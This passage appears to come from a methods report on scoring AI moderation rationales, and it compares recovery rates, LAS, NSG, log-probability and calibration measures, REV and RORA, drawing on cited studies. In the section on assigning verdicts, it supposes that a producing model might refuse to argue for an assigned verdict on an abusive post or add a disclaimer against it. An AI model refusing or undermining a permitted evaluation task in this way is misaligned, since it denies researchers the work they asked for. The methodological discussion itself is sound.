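Researchers can compare A and B using only the posts in both disagreement sets. With two options, A and B must have given the same verdict on each of these posts, so the comparison is between two rationales for the same verdict. Suppose there are 75 such posts, and the judge got 55 wrong while A and B both got the other 20 wrong. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out 120 of A's 140 errors in its disagreement set, because B did not make them. If A's rationales are worst for those errors, the shared posts will make its rationales look better than they are overall.

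Reporting the recovery rate separately for each type of disagreement keeps all the cases. In the example, A and B would both score 50% on producing-model errors and 80% on judge errors. Only the posts in the disagreement sets need labels. Labelers should not see the rationales or know which model gave which verdict, and they need a category for posts with no clear answer. González and colleagues suggest removing ambiguous items, because people fall back on their own beliefs when interpreting them. For a platform, it may be better to report those posts as a separate group, since users are most likely to want an explanation for them.

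A third model cannot settle which verdict was right. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes 86 results where a new test for respiratory infections and an existing one disagreed. A third test matched the new one 55 times and the existing one 31 times. The researchers did not treat this as establishing which result was correct, partly because the third test was of the same general kind and had its own limits. Another language model would likewise have its own errors and standards.

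Splitting the set also leaves small groups. B made only 30 of the errors in its set, and recovering 15 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 67% for the recovery rate.

If the researchers want a single figure for each model, they can weight the groups the same way for every model. With equal weight on producing-model errors and judge errors, A and B both score 65%. The interval for B is about 10 points either way, because half of its score comes from those 30 posts.

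A's disagreement set can't give a recovery rate for all 2,000 posts, even if the weights match the platform's own mix. Putting 8% of the weight on A's errors and 92% on its correct verdicts would give about 78%, but the only correct verdicts in the set are the 60 on which the judge was wrong. Weighting can correct for cases that a sample under-represents, but the set excludes all 1,780 correct verdicts on which the judge was also right, and the 60 can't stand in for them.

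The FDA's solution for medical tests also carries over only partly. When two tests agree on a specimen, a laboratory can use the best available method to check whether both were right. In reconstruction, testing a sample of agreement cases gives the loss rate, but no further check can show which correct answers came from the rationale.

Using several judges brings some excluded posts into the test, because one judge may disagree with a verdict that another agrees with. The gain may be modest. If a second judge gets 80 posts wrong, including 40 that both the first judge and A got right, the number of A's correct verdicts under test rises from 60 to 100, which is still about 5% of the 1,840.

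Using several judges also shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of judge. Mayne and colleagues' five predictors ranked the 18 models fairly similarly, with a Kendall's W of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. When the researchers averaged results within different groups of four predictors, the groups' rankings agreed much more closely, with a W of 0.95. But all five predictors worked on the same pool of questions, and judges that each had their own disagreement set would probably agree less. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately, which would show whether an average hides such differences.

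### Assigning the verdict

Researchers could avoid the selection problem by assigning verdicts at random. For each post, they toss a coin to choose "violates" or "does not", tell the producing model to write a rationale for that verdict, and ask the judge which verdict the rationale supports. The judge's independent verdict on the post will differ from the assigned one about half the time, however easy the post is. The disagreements will then be about 1,000 of the 2,000 posts, a random half of every kind of post.

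However, the rationales no longer give the producing model's own reasons for a decision. On about half of the posts, the model has to defend a verdict it would have rejected. Even when the coin matches its own verdict, the model may pick the strongest arguments and leave out its doubts because it was told to defend that verdict. The score would measure how clearly the model can argue for a given verdict, so a model that argues well could score nearly 100% while writing vague rationales for its real decisions.

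The model might also refuse to defend an openly abusive post, or add a disclaimer disagreeing with the verdict it has to support. This would probably happen most on the clearest posts, which the coin toss was meant to include in the test.

No study seems to have directly examined assigned verdicts in this kind of test. The closest evidence is from Mayne and colleagues, who swapped explanations between models, but the outside model had chosen the same answer itself, so it was not defending an assigned one.

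In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time there, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the case to give the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they had the explanation from the model they were predicting, and wrong when they had the other model's. Both explanations supported the original answer, but they implied different rules for deciding the next case.

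Researchers can still use assigned verdicts as a comparison by asking another model to argue for the producing model's actual verdict on each of the 200 disagreements. If the judge recovers 90% of the verdicts from these arguments but only 65% from the producing model's own rationales, then different rationales could have conveyed most of the verdicts the judge missed.

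## Measures that use every case

The recovery rate leaves out cases where the judge already agreed with the producing model, including the 36 posts in the running example where the rationale led the judge to the wrong verdict. Most published measures keep these cases and compare the judge's answers with and without the explanation, so an explanation can lower the score as well as raise it.

### The leakage-adjusted score

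The plain average of Hase and colleagues' case scores of +1, 0 and −1 is the gain in accuracy. Their *leakage-adjusted simulatability*, or LAS, first separates the explanations that give the answer away:

1. The simulator predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone.
2. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, the explanation counts as leaking.
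3. The researchers average the case scores of the leaking explanations, and separately those of the non-leaking ones.
4. LAS is the mean of the two averages, however many cases each group contains.

Equal weights stop the larger group from dominating the score. Otherwise the non-leaking explanations would hardly count, since most explanations leak.

The researchers trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, to simulate the model under test by predicting its outputs. The same simulator had to make all three predictions, so the researchers randomly hid either the input or the explanation during training. Simulators trained without this step relied too heavily on explanations and did poorly when they saw only the input. Because the simulator had learned what the other model tends to answer, its prediction from the input alone is a forecast of that model's answer made without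 seeing the explanation, rather than an independent verdict on the case.

With explanations from the e-SNLI model that wrote them without being given its own answer, the simulator was 93.72% accurate, but the LAS was −15.83 percentage points. Human-written explanations for the same dataset had an LAS of 4.31 points. The harm came from the model's non-leaking explanations. If its leaking explanations did no harm on average, the simulator must have lost at least 32 more right answers than it gained in every 100 non-leaking cases.

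Invented figures for 1,000 cases show how accuracy can be high while the LAS is negative:

| | Leaking | Non-leaking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right without the explanation | 770 | 80 | 850 |
| Recovered | 127 | 3 | 130 |
| Lost | 2 | 46 | 48 |
| Right with the explanation | 895 | 37 | 932 |
| Average case score, in points | +13.9 | −43.0 | +8.2 |

The simulator recovers 130 of the 150 cases it first got wrong, a recovery rate of 87%. That rate excludes the 46 losses in the non-leaking group, because the simulator first got those cases right. The LAS, which counts those losses, is −14.6.

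The LAS also makes these explanations look worse than they are, because it counts each non-leaking case nine times as much as a leaking one. The explanations raised overall accuracy from 85% to 93.2%, and a platform that wants to know how rationales affect its accuracy needs that 8.2-point gain. The LAS is more useful as a warning that some kind of rationale misleads the judge, though the two group averages would show this more clearly.

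The size of the real effect is also uncertain. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66. The published confidence interval of about 1.8 points either way does not cover this variation. When RoBERTa-Large replaced T5 as the simulator, the score for explanations written by people fell from 4.31 to −1.09, although the intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be small.

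The case scores depend on the observer too. When the researchers made the predictions themselves, only 23 of the 85 explanations that had misled T5 also misled the person reading them. Most of the others made no difference to whether the person was right.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne and colleagues call their version of the normalised gain, which starts from blind forecasts, the *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG. The observer's task differs from verdict reconstruction. In one example, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer sees the patient's details, the model's decision and a second patient who differs only in age. It predicts the model's answer for the second patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If age changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention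 age.

The researchers built 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets covering medical diagnosis, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, each pair was two records from the same dataset that differed in at most two features.

The predictor always sees the original answer, so a rationale that consists only of "I chose 'violates'" should have an NSG close to zero, even though its recovery rate could be 100%. To raise the NSG, the rationale for the post about the bus would have to help the predictor guess the producing model's verdict on a different post, such as a newspaper report containing the same slur. If the rationale mentions the exception for journalism and the producing model removes the report anyway, the rationale will probably mislead the predictor and lower the NSG.

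The NSG therefore gives some evidence about faithfulness, which the recovery rate does not. But it can't show whether someone reading the rationale could work out the original verdict, because the predictor already has that verdict.

Unlike a recovery rate, the NSG can be negative. Averaged over all 18 models, it was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where several models had negative scores. The lowest score Mayne and colleagues quote is −30.4%, for gemma-3-12B-it, which means the predictors did worse on those dilemmas with its explanations than without them. The model's average over all seven datasets was still 33.7%.

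A positive NSG can also hide losses. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, an NSG of 34.7%. Mayne and colleagues' main results do not separate the recoveries from the losses, but the identity that links them to the normalised gain can be rearranged to show what the recovery rate would be for any assumed loss rate:

r = NSG + ((1 − d)/d)·h

Here d is the 27.5% of predictions that were wrong without the explanation. If the loss rate was 5%, the recovery rate was 34.7% + (72.5 ÷ 27.5) × 5%, or about 48%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

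| Assumed loss rate | Implied recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 87% |

All four rows fit the published accuracies, so a recovery rate of 48% in one experiment is not necessarily better than an NSG of 35% in another. These recovery rates are also calculated on cases where the predictor made a wrong forecast with the original answer in view, rather than on cases where its own verdict differed.

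To use the NSG on a platform's posts, researchers need altered posts and the producing model's verdicts on them. The choice of alterations affects the result. In a test with Qwen3-32B, the NSG fell as the second record differed from the first in more features. Posts have no fixed list of features to vary, so a person or a language model would have to write the new versions. Mayne and colleagues used a language model for a set of questions about social stereotypes, but they warn that automatic edits can produce nonsense, such as the medically inconsistent patients that an earlier method created from breast-cancer records.

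### Reporting recoveries and losses separately

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth published the counts that an average hides. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about a passage, GPT-5-mini saw the answer of a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without an explanation of the first answer:

| Explanation | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain in points |
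|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 332 | 43 | 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 265 | 61 | 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 90 | 51 | 3.2 |
| The influential parts, rephrased by GPT-4o-mini | 57 | 37 | 1.7 |
| The most influential word | 58 | 62 | −0.3 |

The researchers found the influential sentences and words by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the model's answer. The single words misled GPT-5-mini slightly more often than they helped it. A count of recoveries alone would miss this, because the last two rows have nearly the same number, 57 and 58. The single words changed whether 120 predictions were right, but the average shows almost no effect.

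The justifications written after the answer are the most similar to the rationales in a moderation system. Losses cancelled out more than half of the 90 recoveries from these justifications, which is a good reason to measure the loss rate for such rationales. Some changes in both directions may have occurred only because GPT-5-mini gave a different answer the second time.

Hong and Roth also tested a randomly chosen sentence from the passage. It raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, so about a quarter of the 16.9-point gain could have come from showing any sentence. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini as the judge, the gain from the influential sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from the reasoning was still 17.9.

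The other study by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, shows how the scoring of "unsure" answers can inflate a gain. A model answered a yes-or-no question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and an observer predicted its answer to a variation of the question. Explanations raised the observer's accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for GPT-4.1. Both observers could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong.

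Much of the improvement came from declining less often. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to variations that GPT-4 had written:

| | Without GPT-4's reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which the observer guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy over all cases | 47.6% | 80.7% |

If the observer's accuracy when guessing had stayed at 84.3%, guessing more often would still have raised its overall accuracy to about 77%, which accounts for 29 of the 33 points. The reasoning may have given the observer good reason to guess, but a forced choice might have shown that it could already predict many of those answers without the reasoning. A recovery rate that counted "unsure" as a disagreement would be inflated in the same way.

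The study's 28 volunteers guessed GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The studies' results also differ on which explanations help most. In Hong and Roth's experiment with passages, reasoning written before the answer did far better than justifications written afterward, but it did slightly worse on the yes-or-no questions. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations for users were more helpful than their reasoning, which was about five times as long. The tasks and models differed, so a platform can't assume that a format that did well in one of these tests will do well in verdict reconstruction.

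### Changes in probability

All the measures so far count a prediction as right or wrong, so they miss changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. If the judge gives a probability for each verdict, researchers can measure how far the rationale moved it towards the producing model's verdict:

change = log₂ P(verdict | case and rationale) − log₂ P(verdict | case)

The result is in bits, and one bit means that the probability doubled. In the following invented example, the producing model chose "violates" for all four posts. The judge answers "violates" whenever it gives that verdict a probability above 0.5:

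| Post | P("violates") without the rationale | With it | Change in bits | Result by counting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.29 | Recovered |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | +2.00 | Missed |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.66 | Kept |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.58 | Kept |

The recovery rate is 50% because the judge recovers A and misses B, but the rationale for B shifted the judge much more. C and D don't affect the recovery rate because the judge's own verdicts already matched the producing model's, although one rationale raised the judge's confidence in its verdict and the other lowered it. The average change over all four posts is 0.59 bits.

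Measuring the judge's probability of each verdict also avoids the selection problem that unstable verdicts cause. If the judge has a 0.7 probability of answering "violates" for the post about the bus, both with and without the rationale, the measured change is zero, whichever verdict it gives in a single answer.

The main drawback of logarithms is that a few extreme cases can dominate the mean. If the judge's probability for the right verdict falls from 0.99 to 0.0001, the change is −13.3 bits, which cancels the gains from 20 posts like C. Researchers should therefore look at the spread of the changes as well as the mean.

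### Why the probabilities need calibration

The judge's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be the producing model's actual verdict.

Without calibration, the average can change even if the rationales give the judge no useful information. Suppose the judge picks the right verdict on 80% of posts with or without rationales. Without them, it gives its chosen verdict a probability of 0.6, which is too low, and with them it gives 0.8. The average change is +0.13 bits, although the judge picks the same verdicts and its probabilities are no better at separating the right ones from the wrong ones. Generic text might have raised its confidence as much.

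Hase and colleagues based their score, the LAS, on whether T5's answers were right or wrong because its probabilities were uncalibrated. When T5 predicted an output from the explanation alone, its probabilities clustered just above 0.33, which is chance level for three options. Yet its predictions from human-written explanations were right at least 85% of the time, so the raw probabilities would have suggested that the explanations were almost no help in predicting the output. *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve that converts a model's raw scores into realistic probabilities, largely solved the problem. They could then divide explanations into up to 100 levels of leakage instead of two, and the LAS typically changed by less than a point.

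In verdict reconstruction, requests with the rationale and requests without it need separate calibration curves, because a judge may be too cautious on one kind of request and too confident on the other. Researchers should fit these curves on posts they do not use for the final score.

Getting the probabilities can be difficult too. Some providers do not reveal them, and when a judge reasons before answering, the reasoning often determines the verdict, so the probability of the final word will be close to 0 or 1. Researchers can instead send each request many times and count the answers. With 20 repeats, though, a verdict with a probability of 2% will usually not appear, so its estimated probability is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common fix is to add a small number to each count, but the result for rare verdicts then depends on the number chosen.

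### Discounting a stated verdict

Scoring a rationale by the plain change in log-probability gives full credit to label leakage. The rationale "I chose 'violates'" may raise the probability of "violates" to nearly 1, so its score in bits would be close to the maximum.

Hase and colleagues used log-probabilities with a penalty for leakage to train models to write better explanations. The training rewarded an explanation for making the output more probable to a simulator that was also given the input, and penalised it for making the output probable when the simulator was given only the explanation. For one model, this lowered the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2%. But only one of the four changes in LAS from this method was statistically significant. The penalty can also discourage good reasons, since a clear reason often makes the output obvious without the input.

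Hanjie Chen and colleagues (2023), in *REV*, put the leak into the baseline instead. For each case, they write a "vacuous" rationale that merely combines the input and the answer in a sentence. For the post about the bus, it might read, "A post in which a woman repeats a slur that a man called her violates the policy." One evaluator model learns to predict the answer from the vacuous sentence alone, and another from that sentence together with the real rationale. The score is the difference in log-probability:

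REV = log P(answer | rationale and vacuous sentence) − log P(answer | vacuous sentence)

A rationale that only repeats the verdict adds nothing to the vacuous sentence, so it should score about zero. But if the evaluator can infer the verdict from the vacuous sentence alone, it already gives that verdict a probability close to 1, and even an excellent rationale can't raise it much. The score therefore depends on how the researchers word that sentence and train the evaluators.

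*RORA* also measures a gain in log-probability, but trains its evaluator not to depend on words that leak the label. It finds those words by training a small model to predict the answer from rationales alone, then treating the words that model relies on most as likely leaks. In a moderation rationale, "removed" would probably count as a leak, so the evaluator would have to rely on the reasons. A word such as "banned" is harder to classify because it can both reveal the verdict and state the decisive fact. If the method treats it as a leak, a good rationale may lose credit.

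Both methods measure how much information a particular trained evaluator can use, so another evaluator may give a different score. Training also requires many cases with known verdicts, and it can teach the evaluator the producing model's habits. If it does, neither score is evidence of what a judge with only its own opinion would learn from the rationale. Calibration still matters for both methods because each subtracts one log-probability from another.

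The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | What it ignores | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Correct reconstructions where the judge first disagreed | Losses where the judge first agreed | Independent verdicts and a re-ask baseline |
| Normalised gain on the original cases | Recoveries minus losses, relative to the room for improvement | How many recoveries and losses there were, and whether the text stated the verdict | Answers with and without rationales on a representative sample |
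| Leakage-adjusted score | Average case scores, with equal weight on leaking and non-leaking rationales | The natural proportions of the two groups, and changes in confidence | A third prediction from the rationale alone, and enough non-leaking cases |
| NSG on related questions | Improvement in predicting the model's answers to altered cases | Whether the rationale conveys the original verdict | Altered cases and the producing model's answers to them |
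| Change in log-probability | Movement towards or away from the verdict on every case | Whether reasons or a stated verdict caused the movement | Calibrated probabilities |
| REV | Information beyond a sentence that already contains the verdict | Whether the reasons determined the verdict | Vacuous sentences, two trained evaluators and calibrated probabilities |
| RORA | Information that remains when the evaluator can't rely on likely leaks | Reasons expressed in words that count as leaks | A leak detector, altered rationales, a trained evaluator and calibrated probabilities |
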